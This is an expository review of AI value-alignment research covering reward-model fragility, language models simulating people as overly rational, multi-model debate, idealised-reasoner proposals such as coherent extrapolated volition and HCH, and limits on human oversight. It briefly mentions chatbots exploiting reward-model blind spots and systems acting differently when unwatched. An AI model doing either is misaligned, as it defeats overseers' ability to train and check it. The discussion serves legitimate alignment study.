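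Later work has found more specific weaknesses. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a driver with limited attention made 100 trips on a simple simulated road. No combination of goals, noise and discounting adequately captured how they drove, so the problem was more than a slightly wrong goal.

Reward models for chatbots can be fragile too, especially when preferences are strong. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that answer A beats answer B equal the odds that A beats C times the odds that C beats B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with two refusals of a harmful request that mean nearly the same thing. One reward model gave the first refusal a probability of about 99.9% of beating a harmful answer, and the second 98.2%. These probabilities are close, but the odds are about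 1,400 to 1 and 55 to 1. Because the odds multiply, the first refusal had a 95% probability of beating a milder answer, and the second only 44%. It would take hundreds of human comparisons to tell 99.9% from 98.2%, so people's judgements may do little to correct such a difference.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise both the noisy-rational model and a broader *preferentist* approach, which holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

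One objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The figure of 1.39 doesn't show why the dieter took the cake. If the reason was that a friend had baked it, the dieter might refuse the same cake from a shop, and a machine that had only the number would fail to predict this. Another objection is that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a richer one without political freedom may be unable to rank them or call them equal, but a utility function has to do one or the other. Reward functions that score each moment separately also can't easily represent promises, because whether an action breaks a promise depends on what the person said earlier.

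Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines model how people evaluate their options by several standards, weigh those standards where they can, and then decide. They also propose that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and adds that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

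Mercier and Sperber argue that reasons often don't cause people's actions, which is a problem for machines that learn from those reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this view and reply that reasons can still justify actions. But people also favour whatever is easiest to justify, so a machine that learned only from their reasons might always choose the option that is easiest to justify, such as the cockroach-shaped chocolate.

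Much of the case for preference models as useful approximations comes from their critics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption behind them "wildly successful" in economics and value reward functions for being compact. A full list of someone's preferences between possible futures would be impossibly long and give little guidance about new choices. Mindermann and Armstrong say inferring preferences from choices is often acceptable. The method has also worked in practice, for example in predicting the paths of vehicles for self-driving cars. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that reward models remain central to training chatbots and filtering their answers, although a model that predicts people's comparisons well may still have blind spots that a chatbot can exploit in training.

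Whether the approximation is good enough depends on what the machine does with it. If a navigation app misjudges how much a driver dislikes motorways, the driver loses a few minutes and can pick another route. The risk is greater when people regret their choices and the machine makes those choices easier. A video app that treats every late-night click as a sign of what someone values will offer more of the same, and any further clicks will seem to confirm its assumption.

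## Do language models simulate real people or idealised ones?

A language model has no built-in formula for how people choose. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of people's mistakes, so one might expect it to predict those mistakes better than the noisy-rational model does. Researchers and companies already use language models as stand-ins for people in tasks such as trying out psychology experiments and guessing how customers will respond to a product. The results will be misleading if the simulated people are more sensible than real ones.

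### Predicting what people will choose

The first clear evidence of this problem came from a study of gambles. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) took 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, from a large collection of human data. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The researchers described the gambles to five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked what a participant would choose. They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payout.

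When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Those choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. Models that answered without writing out any steps followed the rule much less closely, but they didn't predict people any better. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether.

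Part of this gap could arise because the models were asked to predict a single participant's choice. If 60% of people take the better gamble on one problem and 90% on another, the best guess is that any one participant takes the better gamble both times. Even a well-informed forecaster's predictions would then look more rational than people's actual choices. But Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and the results were similar.

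When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices than it did for people, and these were closer to what people had actually chosen. So the model could predict less rational choices, but it didn't when the question was about people.

### Why a poor prediction can seem human

People also expect one another to be more rational than they are. In a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices that someone had made between groups of sweets, according to how strongly each choice showed that the person liked one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with rankings based on the noisy-rational model.

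Liu and colleagues gave the same task to language models, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the participants' at 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87. A model can therefore agree with people about what a choice reveals and still be bad at predicting choices. Simulated people may seem so convincing because readers also expect others to be sensible, and so don't notice that the simulation is too sensible.

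The comparison is incomplete because nobody asked people to predict others' choices in the 9,831 gambles. Faro and Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they really are, so human forecasters would probably make the same kind of error as the models, though it is unclear whether their error would be as large.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers train separate models to match people's expectations and to match their behaviour. Someone who asks an assistant for advice may want it to expect people to behave sensibly, but an economist testing a pension scheme on simulated savers needs them to make the mistakes that real savers make.

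### Reasoning models and conversational models

Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 Americans to choose between gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the options involved gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some versions stated the probabilities, and others listed past payouts.

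Among the leading models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who always maximises the average payout. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Comparisons between versions of the same freely available models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of this difference.

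The conversational models were less rational, but they did not imitate people well. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human participants most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42. Conversational models were also more easily swayed than people by the order of the options and by whether a choice involved gains or losses. Replacing the stated probabilities with a list of past payouts made all the leading models behave more like people, especially the conversational ones.

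These results all come from three basic pairs of gambles, which Ge and colleagues modelled on classic problems where people depart from the rational answer. People's choices correlated with the payout rule at 0.14 for these gambles, against 0.48 in the much larger set, so the size of the gap between people and models depends heavily on which gambles researchers pick. Ge and colleagues also asked the models to make their own choices, not to predict people's. A model that always maximises its own payout might still predict that people won't. Liu and colleagues got similar results from both kinds of question with models from 2024, but this may not hold for reasoning models.

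### Why larger models can look more human

An economics study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from about 2023 and 2024 sixteen questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Larger and newer models were more rational on the ten questions about beliefs, such as how much weight to give a base rate. Most of Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers were correct on two of these questions, compared with five for the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash and all ten for the large Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the other six questions, which were about preferences, larger and newer models tended to make more human errors. Most of Claude 2's answers matched the typical human answer on one of the six, compared with three for Claude 3 Haiku and four for the larger Claude 3 Opus.

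Some of the conflict comes from what "rational" means. In one of the preference questions, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the paired question, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, you choose between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option only in the first version, which is another framing effect. Bini and colleagues count taking the certain option both times as rational, because a risk-averse person would do so under expected utility.

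But the average outcome is $1,500 whichever option you take, so the payout rule that Liu and Ge used to define rationality doesn't favour either. Even a model that calculates average payouts perfectly must choose on some other basis, which could easily be a pattern picked up from human writing. The same model could therefore appear to calculate perfectly on one set of gambles and to choose like a person on the other.

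The models' familiarity with the questions may matter too. The preference questions resemble famous published ones, and the models were probably trained on text describing the usual human answers. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, wrote new gambles to make memorised answers less likely. One of Bini and colleagues' attempts to correct the models fits this explanation. They told the models to act as rational investors, summarised prospect theory and warned them against the mistakes it describes. On three questions related to the theory, this lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.

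Calculation, by contrast, seems to make models' answers more rational. When Bini and colleagues asked the models whether they had relied on intuition or analysis, those that reported analysis were about 40 percentage points more likely to answer the preference questions rationally. None of the 12 was a reasoning model like those Ge and colleagues tested. In Liu's experiment, GPT-4o came closest to the payout rule when it wrote out its steps. Models therefore probably give rational answers when they calculate and the calculation settles the question, and more human ones otherwise. To confirm this, researchers would need to give the same models all three sets of questions.

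### Too alike, and sometimes too nice

A simulation can get an average effect right and still misrepresent people. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had models take part in nine business experiments that other researchers had recently repeated with human participants. In one, people acting as sellers set a higher minimum price for an auction when there were more bidders. The models mostly reproduced effects like this one, but their answers weren't spread out the way people's were.

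The spread matters for planning. If half of a shop's customers order 10 items and half order 30, a simulation in which everyone orders 20 has the right average, but a shop that stocks 20 items per customer will be unable to fill half the orders. Zhang and colleagues could narrow the gap by adjusting how randomly the models chose their words. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the match in some experiments and worsened it in others.

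Simulated people can also be idealised without being more rational. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models give the textbook solution to well-known games because they have read it, while people have to work it out with limited minds. One comparison Teo collected doesn't fit this argument well. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the textbook solution is to betray. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people, so it was imitating someone kinder than the average player rather than more calculating. Teo also cites an experiment on dividing money in which models with stronger reasoning moved closer to the theoretical solution, so models may become less kind as they get better at calculating.

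Models can also give the wrong reasons for a choice. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings. When models simulated the women's reasons, the results were often plausible but tended to repeat the product description and miss what had put a particular woman off. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so some explanations may be justifications they thought of later. A company deciding whether to cut the price or change the texture would still want to know which complaint its customers make.

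### Training on human choices

The most direct remedy is to train a model on what people do instead of what they write. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, by further training a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of people's decisions in many psychology experiments. Each experiment appears as ordinary text, with the instructions followed by one participant's choices in order, and the model learns to predict the next choice. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicts behaviour across a broad range of tasks, often better than theories that psychologists designed for a single task.

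Psych-101 doesn't link one person's behaviour in different experiments, though, so Centaur can learn that people in general dislike losses, but not whether someone who explores widely in one game will also be generous in another. Asano and colleagues therefore had about 600 people each complete several tasks from a set of twelve. The tasks covered learning from rewards, choices about risk and delay, judging categories and quantities, and dealing with other people. They then trained a new model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

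The researchers scored each model by how much probability it gave to what each person did. When predicting choices about risk and delay from a different kind of task, Cross-Centaur gave each piece of the response a typical probability of about 49%, compared with 45% for a version of Centaur. Cross-Centaur did worse when the researchers swapped in somebody else's earlier choices, so the improvement depended partly on information about the individual.

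These results also show the limits of training on people in general. Asano and colleagues rebuilt Centaur for the comparison by training a small Qwen model on Psych-101. Before that training, the Qwen model scored 47% on the same predictions, which is better than the rebuilt Centaur. The original Centaur might have done better than this small version.

When the researchers left a task out of Cross-Centaur's training completely, the model beat their version of Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks, but mostly by very little. In a game where people learn which of two options gives larger rewards, its simulated players also differed less from one another than the real ones did. Training on human choices has therefore not solved the problem of simulated people being too alike. Even a model that predicts choices accurately may not arrive at them in the way people do.

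### Do models argue one another towards the truth?

If groups reason well because of how argument works, rather than because of something peculiar to human minds, language models might benefit from arguing too. Pecher's master's dissertation, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), tested this idea using the argumentative theory. Four models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. Then, over four rounds, each model criticised the others' answers and revised its own.

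The group's scores rose and drew closer together. They didn't rise when each model revised its answers alone, or when the criticism was irrelevant. Groups of four copies of the same model didn't improve, whatever the model's size, which fits the argumentative theory's emphasis on disagreement.

Yet the mixed group contained one model more than 200 times the size of the smallest, so the weaker members may have learned from a stronger one. A group of four different medium-sized models improved modestly, which suggests that variety helps even without one dominant member. A group of four different small models got worse, so variety isn't enough if none of the models can recognise a good argument. Pecher instructed the models to look for flaws in one another's answers, which people in a discussion do without being told. Each experiment used at most 100 questions and three repetitions, with no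 tests of statistical significance, so the results are only suggestive.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared models with people more closely, using the four-card selection task. Shao took records of 100 human groups that had discussed the task online and replaced each person with a copy of a DeepSeek model that started from that person's first answer. The model ran in either ordinary chat mode or reasoning mode. A second version replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", so that the model couldn't rely on remembering the famous solution. The table shows how often all members of a group ended with the same answer.

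| Outcome | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original cards, all agreed on the right answer | 11% | 54% | 84% |
| Original cards, all agreed on a wrong answer | 13% | 32% | 12% |
| New words, all agreed on the right answer | not tested | 37% | 25% |
| New words, all agreed on a wrong answer | not tested | 43% | 74% |

The human figures are low partly because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. But even of the 45 groups where everyone took part, only 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% for the chat mode and 96% for the reasoning mode.

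Much of the reasoning mode's agreement did not come from argument. On the original cards, its copies reached the same answer in 91% of groups even when they couldn't see one another's messages. In the chat mode, full agreement rose from 31% to 87% when the messages were visible, so discussion did matter there. With the reworded rule, the reasoning mode agreed almost as often but was usually wrong. Shao notes that this rule was less natural, which may have made the task harder. Even so, anyone using these simulated groups to estimate how often people reach agreement would get a figure that is much too high.

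The argumentative theory also predicts that listeners can learn from a debate between others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. However, 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the low starting accuracy left plenty of room to improve.

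Weaker models gained less consistently from the same debates. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could have been chance. Both were far more accurate than the people before the debates, so they had less to gain. Carro and colleagues also let panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave it up more often when they were wrong.

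## Can a machine work out what a person would conclude if perfectly rational?

Simulating people as more sensible than they are is a problem for a company trying to predict its sales, but it could be more useful for a machine that acts on someone's behalf. If a dieter eats cake at parties but would choose fruit after calm thought, a machine that could work out the calmer choice could follow it instead. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several versions of this idea. In each, the machine follows an *idealised reasoner*, a hypothetical version of the person with more knowledge, more time and fewer errors.

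### Advice from a better-informed self

The idea is older than computers. In the nineteenth century the philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would want if they could foresee and vividly imagine the consequences of everything they might do. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reminders of the relevant facts.

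In a 1986 example by Peter Railton, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances, and asks what this adviser would want the real Lonnie to drink. The adviser would choose clear liquids. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the real Lonnie, rather than what he would want for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, someone who knew every street in a city wouldn't need a map, but would still tell a newcomer to take one.

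Accounts like Railton's are called *ideal-adviser theories*. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend theories of this general kind as a promising basis for the ethics of very powerful AI. They argue from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are too complex to specify easily. An ideal-adviser theory describes how to find those values, so no one has to list them.

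In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why an improved version of a person should have this authority. If you want to know the time, you trust someone with good eyesight and a reliable watch because they are more likely to get it right. But on most of these theories, Lonnie's good depends on what the adviser would want for him, so there is no independent fact about it for the adviser to get right. A defender can answer that Lonnie already wants to feel better and is wrong about what milk will do. That is a good answer when the adviser differs from Lonnie only in knowing the facts, but it is weaker when the adviser has been changed so much that he wants different things from life.

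### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humanity. He was planning for a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, and wanted to avoid a small group of programmers imposing their own morality on everyone else.

He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The full definition of volition covers much more than missing facts.

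| Part of the definition | What the machine would estimate |
| --- | --- |
| "Knew more" | What Fred would want if he had the relevant facts |
| "Thought faster" | What he would want after much more thinking, or with a better mind |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What he would want without the traits he would rather not have |
| "Had grown up farther together" | What he would want after more years of living with other people and learning from them |

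The third part can overrule a firm decision. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to stop hating people. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing isn't part of his volition.

To apply this to everyone, the machine would model each person's mind in as much detail as needed. It would estimate how the person's opinions would change if they gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or matured for another fifty years. The simulated people would influence one another. The machine would then compare their wishes and act on those that *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly share them and few strongly oppose them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh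 a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky expected these predictions to be uncertain, and named three things that should make the machine more cautious. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. *Muddle* is how much those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about not having a banana but wouldn't want it once they had it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person today. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

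If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to stop or call a programmer rather than guess. Otherwise its first task would be to work out what system people would want to replace it, so the programmers wouldn't have to get everything right at the start. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine off.

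The method also raises a moral problem, because a model detailed enough to predict a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky suggests the machine could avoid this by using less detailed models, since broad agreement among billions of people may be easier to predict than one individual's choices.

### One person with centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano took a narrower approach, which needs a description of only one person. He set out to define a goal precisely without listing any values. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to find the right standard instead of the standard itself.

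The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* outlines the steps. The designers make a mathematical model of a human brain and specify an environment in which that brain can reflect on what is good for centuries. The machine's goal is whatever *utility function*, or scoring rule for outcomes, the simulated person finally settles on. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form of such a goal:

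U(w) = how good the person would judge the world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

The machine then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value of U(w), given that it does *a*.

This is a definition even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is well defined although nobody can count them. The machine would have to estimate U, and its uncertainty would affect what it did. For example, it might assign a 60% chance that the idealised person would score a new reservoir at 10, and a 40% chance that they would score it at −50 because it floods a valley. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14, so the machine would not build the reservoir if doing nothing scored 0.

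Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restriction. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

He later described another idealised reasoner in *Humans Consulting HCH*. The initials stand for the title, so the name contains itself, and so does the definition:

HCH's answer to a question = what a person would answer if they could consult HCH

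Suppose Hugh is asked whether his town should build a bypass. He can put smaller questions to a machine, such as how much traffic would leave the high street and what shopkeepers would lose. The machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. If Hugh would think for an hour about each question and ask ten smaller ones, and the chain stops after three rounds of questions, the answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours of thought. Each further round multiplies the total by about ten.

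If the chain never stops, many different answers might satisfy the definition, some of them strange, as a commenter pointed out when Christiano's post reappeared in 2018. For instance, if Hugh passed the whole question on and repeated the reply, both "yes" and "no" would fit the definition. Stopping the chain solves this, because the last Hugh has to answer without help.

Christiano called HCH "a pretty problematic model" of a person's enlightened judgement, but thought it was the best precise model available. He also saw a conflict between safety and ability. If Hugh is wary of strange arguments, the system is more likely to reflect Hugh's interests but less likely to find difficult answers.

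### Eight arguments to two

These proposals assume that people reach better conclusions when they think for longer. Experiments on people reasoning alone give some reason to doubt this, as an illustration with invented numbers shows.

A question is evenly balanced, with ten independent arguments on each side, and each argument should double the odds in favour of its side. Vera leans towards "yes". She looks mainly for support and finds eight arguments for her view and two against it. Starting from even odds, she calculates

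2⁸ / 2² = 64

and ends up 64 to 1 in favour, or more than 98% sure. Omar leans towards "no" and searches in the same one-sided way. He finds the eight arguments against that Vera missed and the two in favour that she missed, so he is 64 to 1 the other way. If they combine their lists, there are ten arguments on each side, and the odds are even again.

Vera correctly weighed every argument she found. Her mistake was in how she searched for them, so thinking faster would not necessarily help her. If there were unlimited arguments to find and she kept finding four in favour for each one against, thinking for twice as long would give her sixteen in favour and four against, and odds of 4,096 to 1.

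A defender of idealised reasoners could reply that centuries are long enough for Vera to find all twenty arguments. That is true if the supply is limited and she keeps looking, but someone who is 98% sure has little reason to continue. The defender could also say that an idealised Vera would know about myside bias and allow for it. If she knows that she usually finds eight of every ten arguments for her own side and two of every ten against it, she should expect to find eight and two on an evenly balanced question, and so stay at even odds. This reply is better, but it requires her to know how strong her bias is on each question, because sometimes a person finds eight good arguments to two when one side really does have more.

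### Which errors, and in what order?

To remove Vera's bias for her, the designers would need a norm that separates errors from legitimate differences, and experts still dispute the norms for questions more open-ended than a logic puzzle. Philosophers would disagree, for example, about whether a father's special concern for his own children is a bias or part of what makes him a good father. The designers can't infer the norm from people's behaviour either, because the same choices fit many combinations of goals and mistakes. By choosing a norm before the simulation starts, they would decide part of its conclusion themselves.

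Even choices that look technical can have this effect. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people think less clearly and give less to others. That seems to be a reason to leave it out of the simulated brain, but knowing what hunger feels like is also part of why people care about others who are starving. The designers must also decide whose brain to simulate, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and any of these choices could change the result.

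The order of the corrections may matter as well. Maya has $10,000 and could either pay off her brother's debts or give the money to strangers who need it more. She would like to get rid of any feeling she can't justify, and she would also like to understand vividly what each gift would mean. If she first discards the feelings she can't justify, her special loyalty to her brother goes, and when she then imagines everyone's situation, the strangers' needs seem greater. If she begins by imagining her brother's life in detail, she may come to believe that loyalty needs no further justification. It then survives when she discards the rest. Writing J for the correction that removes unjustified feelings and V for the one that adds vivid understanding,

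J(V(Maya)) ≠ V(J(Maya))

Both end points come from applying the same two corrections to the same person, and the facts don't show which one is the real Maya's ideal.

Letting Maya choose the order doesn't fully solve the problem. She may have no opinion about it, or may change her mind from day to day. Letting the idealised Maya choose is circular, because the designers would need to have produced her already. Yudkowsky recognised this and suggested working in steps. The machine would ask what Maya would count as wisdom if she knew more, then ask the wiser Maya the same question, and continue until the answers stopped changing. But a stable answer isn't necessarily a good one. A sincere member of a cult will usually say that joining it made them wiser, and both versions of Maya could likewise approve of the route that produced them.

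Yudkowsky responds that several end points would be acceptable, as long as each gave people a good world to live in. This seems reasonable if the end points mostly agree. Neither version of Maya wants to burn the money, and a machine that did only what every plausible version of a person would accept could avoid many disasters. It would help less in deciding what to do with the $10,000. For that decision, the two versions are more useful as advisers whose reasons the real Maya can hear and reject.

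### Would a simulated group do better?

Since Vera and Omar correct each other, an obvious improvement is to simulate people who disagree. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he wrote that the machine should not predict what someone would become "alone in a padded cell". HCH instead uses many copies of one person, and a thousand copies of Vera all looking for support for "yes" may find the same eight arguments. The designers could tell half of the copies to argue for "no". Students in Wolfe and Britt's experiment wrote equally one-sided essays for positions they disagreed with, so this might well bring out the missing arguments, but every copy would still share Vera's sense of which arguments are strong.

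Shared errors can limit how much a simulated group gains from majority voting. Suppose each member answers 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of a large enough group is almost never wrong. But suppose a shared bias misleads all of them on 20% of questions. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each member still scores 70%, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, and even a million members can't do better than 80%.

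Errors of this kind are likely if one AI system simulates everybody. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents' mistakes may be more alike than human researchers' mistakes, because the agents share training data, training methods and internal settings. A model that expects people to be more rational than they are could make the same mistake about Vera and Omar, however different their opinions are.

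Simulated debate could also spread persuasive falsehoods, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues instructed it to argue for conspiracy theories. Simulated people would depend on the machine for every fact they check, while real people can sometimes check for themselves. An argument that works on nearly everyone might persuade the whole group, and the designers would see only that the group had agreed.

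On moral questions, it isn't clear what would count as getting the answer right. Discussion helps most when the person who has the answer can prove it to the others. Bowkis and colleagues, writing about AI safety research, describe tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Many moral questions seem to fit this description. They point out that physics has often recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity forced them to abandon it. No experiment could similarly show how much a chimpanzee's suffering matters compared with a person's.

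Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect moral agreement anyway. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove. He also argues that hatred tends to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. The second argument is doubtful, since many people can hate the same minority. Yudkowsky himself worried that 80% of humanity might turn out selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he thought programmers who wrote one would be taking over the world. Instead, he relied on the Last Judge to stop the machine if the result was terrible. But a judge who rejected every surprising result would also reject real moral progress. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because of its improvements.

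A simulated group whose members disagree would probably be better than a simulated individual at finding relevant arguments. It would be less useful for deciding between those arguments on a moral question, because its members could come to agree for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

### If evolution shaped the values

An idealised reasoner has to start from somebody's values, and natural selection helped to shape those. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use the example of a pill to explain why this is a problem. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values without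 any tendency to make them morally correct, so we aren't justified in holding them.

Some of these arguments challenge particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not concern for everyone's good, and François Jaquet argues that it undermines the preference for our own species. Others, such as Sharon Street's, challenge moral beliefs in general, at least if moral truth is independent of what people think.

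An idealised person who "knew more" would know these arguments, and might give up some deeply held values because of them. Dale and Saad add that an AI system could change its own values in response, whether or not the arguments are sound. Designers cannot avoid the most sweeping version by telling the machine to follow the true moral theory or an idealised reasoner, because the judgement that it should do so is also a value. Dale and Saad consider the sweeping versions the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to abandon most of one's beliefs. Under narrower versions, some values can still be used to correct others.

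If moral truths depend on people's attitudes, there may be no independent truth that evolution could have led us to miss. Similarly, our table manners would have been different if our customs had been different, but nobody concludes that they are mistaken. Ideal-adviser theories can naturally use this defence, but it makes Enoch's question harder to answer, because it is then less clear why idealised attitudes would be more correct than actual ones.

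The argumentative theory adds a further problem. If reasoning evolved for persuading people and judging what they say, natural selection shaped both our values and the ability we would use to correct them. People who misjudged arguments about bears or berries could get eaten or go hungry, but it is harder to see how a mistake about moral truth would have harmed them. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment. In a moral parliament, several moral views share influence over a decision, so the result depends less on any single view being correct.

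### Helping real people to judge

Researchers can try to help actual people think better instead of predicting what improved people would think. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI developers depend on human judgement at every stage. People choose training data, compare answers, audit finished systems and monitor them in use. They identify five bottlenecks in this supervision, and the table adds an example of each.

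| Bottleneck | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A rater prefers an answer because it is longer |
| Plural and contested values | Two raters disagree about whether a joke is offensive |
| Limited attention and throughput | A system writes more code in an hour than its supervisor can read in a month |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A supervisor can't tell what the system would have done if nobody had been watching |
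| Verification limited by expertise | A rater without medical training has to check a diagnosis |

An idealised reasoner with unlimited time and knowledge would by definition avoid most of these problems, though not the disagreement about values. But real people, unlike the idealised reasoner, can object when a machine has misunderstood them. Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more work, including more that is beyond their supervisors' expertise.

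So far this has proved difficult. Recchia and colleagues found that a list of suggested checks didn't help freelancers assess a model's answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested other kinds of help with 416 people and 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system had behaved safely or honestly. Without help, a majority-style vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always chose the people's answer on those questions and the model's on the rest would have been right 78% of the time.

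In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from the model, in random order and each with a short rationale. On questions the model got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. It rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions the model got right, so their overall score hardly changed. When the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about values. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. A second method, in which the model divided up the task and left the uncertain parts to people, also made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons don't prove the help caused these changes. Programs that tried to choose between the human and model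 answers did no better on average than always using the better of the two sources.

Those raters worked alone, but other researchers have used AI to help people who disagree talk to each other. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans with opposing views on gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, a language model suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, but neither side's views on gun control changed.

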